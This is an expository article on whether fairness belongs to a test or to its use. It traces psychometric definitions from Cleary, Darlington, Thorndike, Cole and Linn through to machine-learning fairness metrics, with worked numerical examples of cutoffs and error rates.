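# Does Fairness Belong to a Test or to Its Use? The Dispute in Psychometrics and in Machine Learning

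## Scores, criteria and cutoffs

Test fairness is the branch of psychometrics (the science of measuring abilities and other mental traits) that studies whether tests put people from some groups at an unjust disadvantage. Psychologists in the United States began to define fairness mathematically in the 1960s, with college admissions and hiring tests in mind. About half a century later, computer scientists took up the same problem for machine learning models, programs that learn from past cases to give each new person a number, such as the probability of repaying a loan. Writers in both fields disagree about whether a test or model can itself be fair or biased, or whether only a particular use of it can be.

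The same test scores can produce different disparities between groups depending on the cutoff. Suppose that 100 people, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, take an admissions test scored from 0 to 100 and all apply to the same two colleges. The first college has room for 90 and admits everyone who scores at least 20, 48 people from group A and 42 from group B. The second has room for 10 and admits only those who score at least 80, 8 from group A and 2 from group B. Members of group B are therefore seven eighths as likely as members of group A to get into the first college, but only a quarter as likely to get into the second. If we compare rejections instead, the disparity is larger at the first college, which rejects four times as many people from group B as from group A (8 against 2), while the second rejects nearly equal numbers (48 against 42).

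If any of these figures amounts to unfairness, a critic can say that the unfairness lies in how a college uses the test, since the same test produces a large gap at one college and a small one at the other. A defender of the older view will reply that the two groups' scores are equally far apart at both colleges, so the test is biased either at both or at neither, and a college's admissions policy cannot change that.

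*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the urgency of the question to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited racial discrimination by recipients of federal money, including universities, and, under Title VII, by employers. People immediately began to ask whether existing tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade. Between 1966 and 1976, psychometricians proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, most of them with black and white Americans in mind.

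Those definitions concern what "fair" should mean and do not explain why groups score differently. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote in 1961 that the only question tests can answer directly is "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?" A gap in scores does not by itself show that a test is biased. Nancy Cole of the Educational Testing Service, a large American maker of tests, gave two examples in a paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993). On a sound achievement test, students with an A average should outscore students with a B average, and equal scores would be suspicious. If right-handed students outscore left-handed ones, an examiner should investigate, perhaps starting with whether everyone had to write at a right-handed desk. Most of the definitions in dispute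 therefore set aside the raw gap and compare scores, or decisions, with what the same people later achieve. Anyone with the data can make that comparison without knowing what caused the gap.

### One hundred applicants

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" within machine learning, and psychometricians have their own names for the same quantities. The notation below is Hutchinson and Mitchell's, with one addition.

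The *score*, R, is the number that a test or model gives a person. The *criterion*, Y, is the later outcome that the user of the score wants to predict, such as college grades or success in a job. A denotes *group* membership. The *cutoff*, or threshold, t, is the score at or above which the user selects a person, and the *decision*, D, is 1 for those selected and 0 for everyone else. A *use* of a test includes the score, the purpose, the population, the cutoff or other decision rule, and the consequences for the people on either side of it.

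In the simplest case Y also has two values, success and failure. Where success comes in degrees, somebody must decide what level counts as success. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, an earlier research report, calls this level the criterion pass point, and she admits that institutions often care about how far a person exceeds it. She imagines a known number of applicants and a smaller number of openings, and looks for score cutoffs that fill the openings exactly. A college that works this way sets its cutoff partly by how many people apply and how many places it has. If twice as many people with the same spread of scores applied for the selective college's 10 places, the college would have to raise its cutoff above 80 and reject some applicants it would have admitted the year before.

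Now suppose we knew how each of the 100 applicants would do if admitted, which no admissions office can know. Fifty would succeed and fifty would fail. The table shows the results at the open college (cutoff 20), the selective college (cutoff 80) and a third college with 40 places and a cutoff of 60.

| | Cutoff 20 | Cutoff 60 | Cutoff 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, would succeed | 49 | 30 | 9 |
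| Selected, would fail | 41 | 10 | 1 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 1 | 20 | 41 |
| Rejected, would fail | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Selected from first group / second group | 48 / 42 | 27 / 13 | 8 / 2 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 60% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 82% | 20% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 75% | 90% |

The five rates, with the figures for the college that has 40 places, are these:

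- The *base rate*, Pr(Y = 1), is the share who meet the criterion: 50 of 100.
- The *selection rate*, Pr(D = 1), is the share whom the college selects: 40 of 100.
- The *true positive rate*, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share selected among those who would succeed: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The *false positive rate*, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share selected among those who would fail: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- The *positive predictive value*, Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share who succeed among those selected: 30 of 40, or 75%.

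The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 30 people form the numerator of both. An applicant who could do the work cares about the true positive rate, which is the chance that people like her get in. The college cares about the positive predictive value, which is the share of its entrants who will cope. As the cutoff rises from 20 to 80, the true positive rate falls from 98% to 18% and the positive predictive value rises from 54% to 90%, so raising the cutoff can improve the college's record while rejecting many applicants who could do the work.

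An investigator can use any of these rates to test fairness by computing it separately for each group and comparing the results. At the cutoff of 60, the selection rate is 54% for the first group (27 of 50) and 26% for the second (13 of 50). Psychometricians often call the true positive rate *sensitivity*, and they report *specificity*, which is one minus the false positive rate. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) use both terms in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, but they classify people by the ability that the test measures, while the table classifies them by a later outcome. Errors occur under either classification because tests are fallible. A person without the ability may pass on an exceptionally good day, and a person with it may fail.

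In a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Jinghua Liu and Neil Dorans point out that nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done. Real colleges can therefore fill in the first two rows of the table but not the next two. They can compute the selection rate and the positive predictive value, but they can only estimate the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The selective college has the least information, because it sees the outcomes of only 10 applicants in 100, while the open college sees 90.

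### Tests and models

All of this has close counterparts in machine learning. A question on a test, which psychometricians call an item, corresponds to a *feature* of a model, one of the facts about a person that the model uses. The answer to the question corresponds to the value of the feature, for instance an income of $40,000. Scoring a test is itself a simple model, as Hutchinson and Mitchell observe, because it usually means adding up the item points, perhaps with weights. The test score corresponds to the model's output, and the cutoff to the decision threshold.

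The word "selected" needs care when translated between the two fields, because people don't always want to be selected. A college applicant does, so a false positive works in her favor. But a model may select people for a police search, where a false positive is an imposition, or for an extra medical check, where it is a precaution. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but different people have grounds for complaint.

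Models also differ from most tests in that their output is often a probability, to which software commonly applies a *default threshold* of 0.5. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness across intersecting groups, gives the usual justification that 0.5 is the best threshold when the scores estimate probabilities and both kinds of error are equally bad. Let p be the probability that a person would succeed, c₁ the loss from selecting someone who fails, and c₂ the loss from rejecting someone who would have succeeded. Selecting the person has an expected loss of (1 − p)c₁ and rejecting them has an expected loss of p·c₂, so selection has the lower expected loss when p exceeds c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). If the two losses are equal, that fraction is 0.5. If rejecting a good applicant is nine times as bad as accepting a bad one, it is 0.1. Using the default of 0.5 therefore treats the two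 errors as equally bad, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately.

Capacity can override the judgement, as it does at the two colleges. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed model gives each person a risk score and a separate rule sets the threshold. When there is enough capacity to deal with everyone flagged, the rule sets the threshold that best fits the operator's priorities among safety, workload and equality between groups. When capacity runs short, the rule raises the threshold until the number of people flagged fits the resources, and those priorities no longer determine it. The model is the same in both cases. Despite this close parallel with testing, Hutchinson and Mitchell found the question of whether fairness belongs to the model or to its use "largely implicit or missing" in machine learning research.

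### What "fair in itself" could mean

People who call a test fair in itself may mean that it is fair at any cutoff, for any purpose, or in any population. One of these claims can be true of a test while another is false.

Some definitions of fairness don't involve a cutoff. A score has *calibration within groups* if, among people with a score of r, the proportion who succeed is r in every group: Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. The formula includes neither the cutoff t nor the decision D, so an investigator can check it before any college or lender has set a cutoff. The same is true of the definition that the psychometrician T. Anne Cleary published in 1968, which requires a single line to predict the criterion from the score equally well for every group. A definition of this kind is a *test-level criterion* ("criterion" here means a standard of judgement,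 not Y). Equality of true positive rates is a *use-level criterion*, because computing a true positive rate requires a cutoff. Atif and Giudici (2026) make this point about credit scoring in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. A lender's threshold may reflect its appetite for risk, the design of the loan or the state of the market. They argue that an audit based on approvals and refusals therefore assesses "the model combined with a specific decision rule", and that the same model can look more or less fair when the lender moves the threshold.

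A use-level criterion may happen to hold at every cutoff. If the two groups of 50 had exactly the same distribution of scores, their selection rates would be equal whatever cutoff a college chose, and the test would be fair in that one respect. The criterion would still be use-level, because someone has to look at the cutoffs to find out whether it holds.

Calibration does not depend on the cutoff t, but it does depend on the test's purpose, because somebody has to choose the outcome Y. Suppose a test predicts first-year grades equally well for both groups at every score. A college then starts using it to predict who will graduate, and students from one group more often leave early for lack of money. The two groups now graduate at different rates at the same score, so the test meets the definition for grades but not for graduation. Cole's paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights gives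 a blunter example. A measurement of height is not biased against women when it shows that men are taller on average, but an employer who used it to judge fitness for a job in which height plays no part would be using it unfairly. Liu and Dorans, in Dorans and Cook's volume, remark that a score has as many external criteria as it has uses. Borsboom and colleagues add that the choice of outcome, and of when to measure it, is "to a significant extent arbitrary", which is one of their reasons for preferring definitions that compare the score with the ability it measures at the time of the test.

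The probabilities depend on the population because they are always proportions among a particular set of people. Testing programmes try to fix that set in advance by naming a target population. For the SAT, the American college admissions test, it is high school juniors and seniors who mean to go to college, but Liu and Dorans note that some younger pupils also take the test. They also warn that people with a weak command of the test's language may score below their mathematical ability on a mathematics test, so a comparison of two groups can depend on how many such people each group contains. Lenders have a similar problem because of the blank rows in the table. As Atif and Giudici explain, a lender often builds its model from the records of the applicants it accepted, since the others never had a loan to repay, and then applies the model to all applicants. A model that is well calibrated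 for accepted applicants in both groups may not be well calibrated for the full applicant pool in each group.

Test makers have an obvious reason to want fairness that does not depend on the cutoff or the population. As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, a test maker may not know in advance exactly who will take the test or how many places a college will have to offer. But no set of studies could establish that a test is fair for every purpose, because each new purpose may bring a new criterion and so a new comparison. It is more modest to claim that, once the purpose and population are settled, a score's fairness does not depend on where a college sets the cutoff, and this claim could be proved. Someone can hold it while granting that the score is fair only for predicting first-year grades, and only among a certain kind of applicant.

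## Fairness as a property of the test

Cleary proposed the first mathematical definition of test bias, a test-level criterion, while she was a researcher at the Educational Testing Service. Later psychometricians offered other criteria that need no cutoff, some for whole tests and some for single questions.

### Cleary's definition

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased if, in predicting a criterion that its designers had in mind, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". To apply this definition to grades, an investigator needs the test scores and later grades of students from two groups. She fits one regression line, the straight line that best predicts grades from scores, to all the students together. She then subtracts each student's predicted grades from the grades the student earned. With any test, some students will do better than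 predicted and some worse, but the test is biased if the errors are mostly in one direction for one group.

Suppose two equally large groups have the same spread of scores, from 0 to 60, and the common line predicts a grade average of 0.5 + 0.04R for a student with score R. Students who score 50 have a predicted average of 2.5, but those in group A actually average 2.75 and those in group B average 2.25. The gap is the same at every other score, so the common line underpredicts group A's grades by a quarter of a grade point and overpredicts group B's by the same amount. In Dorans and Cook's volume, Liu and Dorans use errors of this size to illustrate Cleary's definition.

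Cleary counted errors in either direction as bias, but she thought the term suggested unfairness particularly when the predictions were too low. In the example, a college that admits the students with the highest predicted grades will reject some members of group A who would have done better than some members of group B it admits.

The investigator can make the same check by fitting a separate line to each group. If the two lines coincide, a single line fits both groups and the test has regression invariance. If they are parallel but at different heights, as in the example, the common line consistently predicts too high for one group and too low for the other.

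Cole explains that when the lines differ, a college that accepts this definition must predict each applicant's grades from the line for his or her own group. That restores accuracy on average, but Liu and Dorans point out that people may think it unfair to treat applicants differently by group. The two would rather find additional predictors that bring the lines together, which they admit is hard. Cole's worry is that separate lines penalize a group whose grades the test predicts badly. In the extreme case, scores are unrelated to grades in group B, so the best prediction for every member is the group's average grade. If the college requires a higher predicted grade, it will reject every member of the group, including those who would have done very well.

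### The SAT at integrated colleges

Cleary tested the SAT partly in response to Clark and Plotkin, who had suggested in 1963 that it might not predict the success of black students at integrated colleges. They had studied students who applied for aid to enter such colleges between 1952 and 1956. Cleary saw two weaknesses in their evidence. The students with complete records were highly selected, and the narrow range of scores in such a group makes any relation between scores and grades harder to see. These students had also attended colleges of very different selectivity, so an able student at a demanding college might have earned lower grades than a weaker student elsewhere. Cleary therefore compared black and white students within the same college.

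Few colleges had enough black students for the comparison, and administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many they had. Most colleges kept no record of race. At the first college Cleary used, a state-supported institution in the East with about 5,000 male students, two people independently classified students by race from photographs in the school's files, and a third settled disagreements. Cleary checked the results against a list from the NAACP. She drew two samples of white students, one at random and one matched to the black students by curriculum and class. Without the matching, a difference between the lines might have come from the courses students took. Where she could, she used high school rank as well as SAT scores to predict grades.

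At two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for black and white students. At a third college, in the Southwest, the lines differed significantly, and the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favor of black students at that college. She drew no general conclusion, because three colleges could not represent the country. The results at the eastern colleges are also weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. The second had 10,000 full-time students, but Cleary counted only 148 black students among them, and with so few, a modest difference between the lines could easily fail to reach significance. Cleary presented the work again in *Test Bias* (1968), in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, and later psychometricians usually cite that version.

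In *Test Bias*, George Temp (1971), also of the Educational Testing Service, extended the comparison to thirteen integrated institutions. He compared regression planes, which replace lines when there are two predictors, such as the verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT. At many of the institutions, a single plane could not predict the first-year grades of both black and white students. Temp looked particularly at whether equations suited to white students would underpredict black students' grades. On the whole, the equations predicted that black students would do about as well as they actually did, or better. But no single conclusion fitted all thirteen institutions, and Temp urged admissions officers to routinely do their own studies.

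Later research mostly agrees about the direction of the errors. Sawyer's *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, a report for ACT, another American testing organization, summarizes a consensus that a single equation for all students tends to overpredict the grades of racial and ethnic minorities and underpredict those of women and older freshmen. So by Cleary's definition, a college's predictions may favor one group and disadvantage another at the same time.

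Her definition compares the score with the criterion and takes the criterion as given. If instructors marked black students' work too harshly, an accurate test would overpredict their grades, and by her definition the test would be biased in their favor. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the related possibility that the SAT is biased against black students, but less so than college grades are. These studies cannot rule that out, because they have no measure of achievement apart from the grades.

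### Darlington's four definitions

In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington translated Cleary's condition into correlations, so that he could compare it with its rivals. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. To include group membership, the investigator codes members of group A as 1 and members of group B as 0. Let ρAR be the correlation between group and score, ρAY the correlation between group and criterion, and ρRY the correlation between score and criterion. Darlington's four definitions, as Hutchinson and Mitchell set them out, differ in how strongly the score of a fair test may correlate with group:

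- *ρAR = ρAY / ρRY.* This is Cleary's condition. Among people with the same score, group membership has no remaining correlation with the criterion.
- *ρAR = ρAY.* The score is as strongly correlated with group as the criterion is. Darlington derived this version from a proposal by Robert Thorndike about how many people to select from each group.
- *ρAR = ρAY × ρRY.* Among people who do equally well on the criterion, group membership has no remaining correlation with the score.
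- *ρAR = 0.* The score has no correlation with group, whatever the two groups later achieve.

The division and the multiplication both come from the formula for a partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities when a third is held constant. The partial correlation between group and criterion, with the score held constant, is zero when ρAY − ρAR × ρRY = 0. Solving for ρAR gives Cleary's condition. Exchanging the score and the criterion gives ρAR − ρAY × ρRY = 0, the version with the product. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the translation of Cleary's condition is exact only if the variables have a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables.

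The table shows the value of ρAR that each definition requires. In the first three numeric columns, ρAY is 0.2, the value Darlington used in his graph.

| Definition | ρAY = 0.2, ρRY = 0.5 | ρAY = 0.2, ρRY = 0.8 | ρAY = 0.2, ρRY = 1 | ρAY = 0, ρRY = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρAR = ρAY / ρRY | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ρAR = ρAY | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ρAR = ρAY × ρRY | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
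| ρAR = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fairly ordinary predictor (ρRY = 0.5), the four definitions require different correlations, so a test that satisfies one violates the other three. Cleary's condition, Thorndike's and the version with the product agree if the score predicts the criterion perfectly. The zero-correlation requirement agrees with the other three only if group and criterion are uncorrelated, as in the last column.

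As the test predicts less well (as ρRY falls), Cleary's condition allows the score to differ more between the groups, while the version with the product allows it to differ less. If ρRY were 0.1, Cleary's condition would require a correlation of 2 between group and score, which is impossible, so no test that predicted this badly could be fair by that definition. Thorndike's version is the geometric mean of the other two and so always lies between them, but Darlington did not recommend it as a compromise, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". In the end he preferred an adjustment that puts an explicit value on selecting members of a particular group.

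None of the four formulas contains a cutoff, so a college cannot resolve these conflicts by changing its cutoff. People who agree that fairness is a property of the test must still choose among definitions.

Darlington had a causal argument for the version with the product. If the ability behind the criterion also produces the test score, group membership should make no difference to the scores of people with equal ability. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected in 1976 that the criterion is usually only a stand-in for ability. College grades, for example, come years after the entrance test and cannot have caused anyone's score on it. The objection does not apply if we compare people of equal ability at the time of the test, instead of people who later earn equal grades.

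### Comparing people of equal ability

Test makers make this comparison one question at a time. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability answer it correctly at different rates depending on their group. Let θ be ability, let A be group, and let I be 1 for a correct answer. An item is unbiased if Pr(I = 1 | θ, A = a) is the same for every group a at every level of θ. Janice Scheuneman gave this definition in 1979.

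Two groups can have different overall success rates on an item without differential item functioning. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people with high ability and 40% of people with low ability answer an item correctly. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have high ability, the overall success rates are 64% and 52%. The item is unbiased by Scheuneman's definition, because the whole gap comes from the difference in ability. If only 60% of the high-ability members of group B answered correctly, compared with 80% in group A, the item would be suspect. Its wording might require knowledge unrelated to the subject of the test. The test maker would look for a cause and might remove the item.

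*Measurement invariance* extends the idea to the whole score. It requires that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In symbols, Pr(R = r | θ, A = a) does not depend on a. Borsboom and colleagues use a simple model in which a score equals a constant, plus a weight times ability, plus random error. The model can differ between groups in three ways. A lower constant reduces the score of everyone in the group. A smaller weight means that the score rises less with ability. A larger error makes scores depend more on chance. Liu and Dorans, in Dorans and Cook's volume, distinguish strict invariance, in which all three match, from looser kinds. Strong invariance lets the size of the error vary, and weak invariance lets the constant vary too, so equally able people from different groups can have different expected scores.

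Under strict invariance, equally able people from the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so they have the same chance of reaching any cutoff. The groups as a whole can still have different error rates.

Measurement invariance usually conflicts with Cleary's condition when the groups differ in ability, as the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997. Suppose ability is normally distributed with an average of 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The test score is a person's ability plus a random error whose standard deviation is 5 for everyone, so the test is measurement invariant. Within each group, ability accounts for 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. The best estimate of a person's ability therefore lies 80% of the way from the group's average to the person's score. For people who score 60, the estimate is 60 in group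 A and 58 in group B.

If grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups, group B students who score 60 will on average earn lower grades than group A students with the same score. A common line will overpredict group B's grades, so by Cleary's definition the test is biased in group B's favor. To satisfy Cleary's condition, the test maker would have to give group B students 2.5 points less than equally able group A students. Borsboom and colleagues note that a test maker could do this by adding items biased against the lower-scoring group, and they think a definition of an unbiased test is poor if a test can meet it this way.

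A defender of Cleary can answer that a college sees applicants' scores, not their abilities. In the example, a score of 60 predicts lower grades for group B, and an admissions officer who ignores this will make worse predictions. Borsboom and colleagues want people of equal ability to get equal scores, whereas Cleary wants equal scores to predict equal grades.

The example also shows that ordinary measurement error, rather than a defect in the SAT, could explain the overprediction Cleary and Temp found. Such error would produce the same pattern wherever the groups differ in average ability. Borsboom and colleagues point out that reversing the direction of prediction can even reverse the conclusion about bias. Suppose that grades are on the same scale as the test and measure ability with as much error. Among students with grades of 60, the average test score is then 60 in group A and 58 in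 group B. An investigator who predicts scores from grades will conclude that the test is biased against group B, while one who predicts grades from scores will conclude that it favors group B.

### Using the test to measure ability

Both differential item functioning and measurement invariance require the investigator to compare people of equal ability, but nobody can observe ability directly. Hutchinson and Mitchell say that the best available measure is often the test that contains the item in question. They quote Neil Dorans, who considered it an advantage that an item study compares the item with "something that the test producer controls, namely a test score". This is convenient because the investigator need not wait four years for grades. But if the score is itself biased, people with equal scores are not equally able.

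Suppose that a mathematics test has 50 questions in difficult English, and that the language lowers the scores of group B by about 5 points, spread evenly over the questions. An investigator compares people from both groups who answered 30 questions correctly. The members of group B are probably better at mathematics, but she cannot tell this from their scores. Since everyone she compares has the same total, the two groups have the same average success rate over the 50 questions. One question can therefore look harder for group B only if others look easier for it, and a disadvantage that affects all the questions equally will not show up at all. The method can find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it cannot show that the rest is fair.

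Cleary had run into this limit in earlier work with Thomas Hilton. They looked for items on the Preliminary SAT, a shorter test for younger students, on which one group did worse than its results on the other items would suggest. They judged the items unbiased and concluded that any discrimination would lie mostly in the test as a whole. Cleary began her 1966 report with that finding and then turned to college grades, a standard outside the test.

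To check measurement invariance for whole scores without relying on grades, an investigator needs people who have taken several editions of the test. Liu and Dorans warn in Dorans and Cook's volume that such people tend to be self-selected. The editions may also share a flaw, such as difficult English. Using college grades avoids judging the test by other editions of itself, but the grades may themselves be unfair.

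### What remains besides the cutoff

Despite these difficulties, test-level criteria were still useful to test makers, who have to choose questions before anyone applies to college. A test maker can rewrite or drop a question, and can compare regression lines wherever colleges supply grades, without knowing who will take the test or how many places a college has. Hutchinson and Mitchell connect this with Cleary's job at the Educational Testing Service, where she was concerned with improving tests, whereas the psychometricians who located fairness in a test's use tended to take the test as fixed.

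Of the fairness conditions in this section, only Cleary's and the first three of Darlington's formulas require a criterion variable, and so depend on the test's purpose. Cleary made this dependence explicit by limiting her definition to a criterion for which the test was designed. She called the *test* biased, but connected the word "unfair" with cases where "the use of the test produces a prediction that is too low". Liu and Dorans go further and describe comparing regression lines as a check on a particular use of a score.

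The comparison also depends on what other information goes into the prediction. Liu and Dorans think that if an investigator drops high school grades or test scores from an equation that needs both, the remaining predictors are very unlikely to work equally well for every group. So a college that ignored high school grades might find the SAT biased, while a college with identical students that used them did not.

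Population matters just as much. In Cleary's study, with grades as the criterion each time, the SAT satisfied her condition at two colleges and failed it at a third. The students, courses and instructors differed among the colleges. Admission can also separate the groups' regression lines. Robert Linn showed in 1983 that a line that fits the whole population may not fit the students a college admits, if the college chooses them partly for qualities that affect their grades but not their scores. An interviewer who favors hard-working applicants could have this effect. A claim that the SAT is fair by Cleary's definition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the students.

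Even the cutoff matters when a test fails the condition. Suppose the line for group A is 0.5 + 0.05R, the line for group B is 1.5 + 0.03R, and the common line is 1.0 + 0.04R. At a score of 30, the common line predicts a grade average of 2.2, but members of group B average 2.4. At a score of 60, it predicts 3.4, but they average 3.3. The common line underpredicts group B's grades below a score of 50, where the lines cross, and overpredicts them above it. If a college's cutoff is near 30, the error hurts applicants from group B who are close to it, and if the cutoff is near 60, the error helps them. An investigator can detect this test's bias without knowing the cutoff, but she needs the cutoff to say which applicants the bias will harm.

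## Fairness as a property of the use

A test can satisfy Cleary's condition and still leave one group with a much smaller share of the places than its share of the people who would succeed. The psychologist Robert Thorndike raised this objection in 1971. He concluded, in a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, that psychometricians must focus on "fair use of the test scores, rather than on the scores themselves".

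An earlier version of the idea appears in *Socio-Economic Status and Predictive Test Scores* (1951), which claims that fairness, like validity, "resides not in tests or test scores" but in a relation. The paper recommends defining the criterion first and then judging differences in scores by their effect on prediction. Cleary could have agreed, but Thorndike went further by making fairness depend on how many people a college selects from each group.

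### Thorndike's argument

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test with three possible scores: low, middle and high. In both groups, 10% of the low scorers would succeed at college, 50% of the middle scorers and 90% of the high scorers. The same line predicts success in both groups, so the test satisfies Cleary's condition. Group A has 10 low scorers, 30 middle scorers and 60 high scorers. Group B has 60 low scorers, 30 middle scorers and 10 high scorers. If a college admitted all 200, 70 members of group A and 30 members of group B would succeed.

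The college has 70 places and admits the high scorers, 60 from group A and 10 from group B. Group B contains 30% of the people who would succeed but gets 14% of the places. Among those who would succeed, 21 of 30 in group B have middle or low scores, compared with 16 of 70 in group A. Camilli (2006) writes in *Test fairness* that lower-scoring groups "bear the burden of the test's fallibility", even though the test treats individuals alike.

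Thorndike proposed that a college should select from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If tₐ is the cutoff for group a, then Pr(R ≥ tₐ | A = a) / Pr(Y = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group. This is the group's selection rate divided by its base rate, and only the selection rate depends on the cutoff. In the example, the college would have to give 49 places to group A and 21 to group B. It would turn away 11 high scorers from group A, each with a 90% chance of success, and admit 11 middle scorers from group B, each with a 50% chance. About 59 of its entrants would succeed instead of 63.

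Thorndike acknowledged that fairness based on each person's predicted performance and fairness based on how the groups perform "will always be in conflict". But Darlington's formulas allow exceptions, such as a test that predicts perfectly.

Thorndike's definition protects groups rather loosely, because the numerator counts everyone the college selects, whether or not they would succeed. The college could therefore satisfy the definition by filling group B's 21 places with low scorers, nearly all of whom would fail.

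### Definitions that need a cutoff

In 1973, Cole published a definition that she called a refinement of Thorndike's. It requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection whatever their group. In symbols, Pr(R ≥ tₐ | Y = 1, A = a) must be the same for every a, which means equal true positive rates. In the example, the college would have to admit about 44 people from group A and 26 from group B, so that about 57% of the capable applicants in each group got in.

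This definition protects applicants who could do the work. If a test predicts badly in one group, the college must select more people from that group, because a bad test misses more of the capable applicants. Cole thought the college should bear this burden because it chose the predictor. She granted that an institution that invests heavily in each person has a legitimate interest in their success, but she found it harder to put that interest first for a public college or a government agency.

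In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied hiring, defined unfair discrimination as occurring when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that he knew an employer can observe success but not its probability. In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass made the idea practical by estimating that probability from the score. They required that people exactly at their group's cutoff have the same chance of success, Pr(Y = 1 | R = tₐ, A = a), in every group.

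Cole named this the employer's model because the employer decides how much risk to take. Suppose an employer wants at least a 70% chance that a new worker will reach a performance rating of 50, and that actual ratings are normally distributed around the predicted ones. The predicted rating then has to be at least about half a standard error (the typical size of the prediction errors) above 50. If the standard error is 10 in group A and 20 in group B, applicants from group A need a predicted rating of about 55 and those from group B need about 60. The two groups can therefore need different cutoffs even if they have the same regression line, as Cleary required.

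Cole objected, as she did to separate regression lines, that poorer predictions disadvantage the group they are made for. This is true when an employer wants a better than even chance of success. An employer who would accept a 30% chance would set the cutoff half a standard error below 50, and the same poor predictions would then help group B.

Two years later, in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, Linn (1973) defined, but did not advocate, a criterion that concerns everyone at or above the cutoff instead of only those exactly at it. It requires the positive predictive value, Pr(Y = 1 | R ≥ tₐ, A = a), to be the same for every group. An institution that meets it can expect entrants from each group to succeed at the same rate.

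In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added conditions on rejection. They paired Cole's condition with the requirement that applicants who would fail have the same chance of rejection, Pr(R < tₐ | Y = 0, A = a), in every group. They paired Linn's with the requirement that the proportion of rejected applicants who would have failed, Pr(Y = 0 | R < tₐ, A = a), be the same in every group. The first pair protects applicants, since those who would succeed have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, and so do those who would fail. The second serves the institution, since its acceptances and rejections are equally reliable in each group.

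Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair. They thought that a college could satisfy the pair built on Cole's condition only if the base rates were equal, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in the argument. If 50% of one group and 30% of another would succeed, a college can still satisfy the pair by selecting 60% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would fail in each group.

All these definitions except Guion's contain tₐ. The table shows what changes when the college in the example keeps the same test and the same 200 applicants but expands from 70 places to 130, enough to admit the middle scorers too. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

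| | 70 places | 130 places |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 60 / 10 | 90 / 40 |
| Chance of success at the cutoff (Einhorn and Bass) | 90% / 90% | 50% / 50% |
| People selected for each one who would succeed (Thorndike) | 0.86 / 0.33 | 1.29 / 1.33 |
| Share selected among those who would succeed (Cole) | 77% / 30% | 99% / 80% |
| Share rejected among those who would fail (converse of Cole) | 80% / 99% | 30% / 77% |
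| Share who succeed among those selected (Linn) | 90% / 90% | 77% / 60% |
| Share who would fail among those rejected (converse of Linn) | 60% / 77% | 90% / 90% |

With 70 places, the college is badly unfair to group B by Thorndike's definition and perfectly fair by Linn's. With 130 places, it is almost exactly fair by Thorndike's definition but unfair by Linn's, because the entrants from group A now include a larger proportion of high scorers. Only Einhorn and Bass's condition holds in both columns. It will hold at any cutoff if the college applies the same cutoff to everyone and people with the same score succeed equally often regardless of group.

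A college that wants to satisfy one of these definitions usually has to set two cutoffs. Cole showed that these cutoffs depend on how many places the college has to fill. The definition gives one equation linking the cutoffs, and the need to fill the places exactly gives another. Together, the two equations determine both cutoffs.

In 1973 Marshall Jones proposed a definition of fairness that can apply to a test or to its use. He ranked applicants once by score and once by the criterion, and compared a group's share of the top n in each ranking. If the shares match for a particular n, such as the number of places at a college, the test is fair "at position n". If they match for every n, the test meets Jones's general standard. Hutchinson and Mitchell therefore classify fairness at position n as a property of the use and the general standard as a property of the test.

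Camilli reports that a committee of the National Research Council later called the definitions of Thorndike, Cole and Linn "performance fair", because they take account of how many people succeed in each group. The committee called selection by predicted performance, and Einhorn and Bass's rule, "test fair", meaning only that these rules rely on what an individual's score predicts. The labels can mislead, because Einhorn and Bass's rule is still about the use of a test, since nobody can apply it without a cutoff.

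### Fair use and biased content

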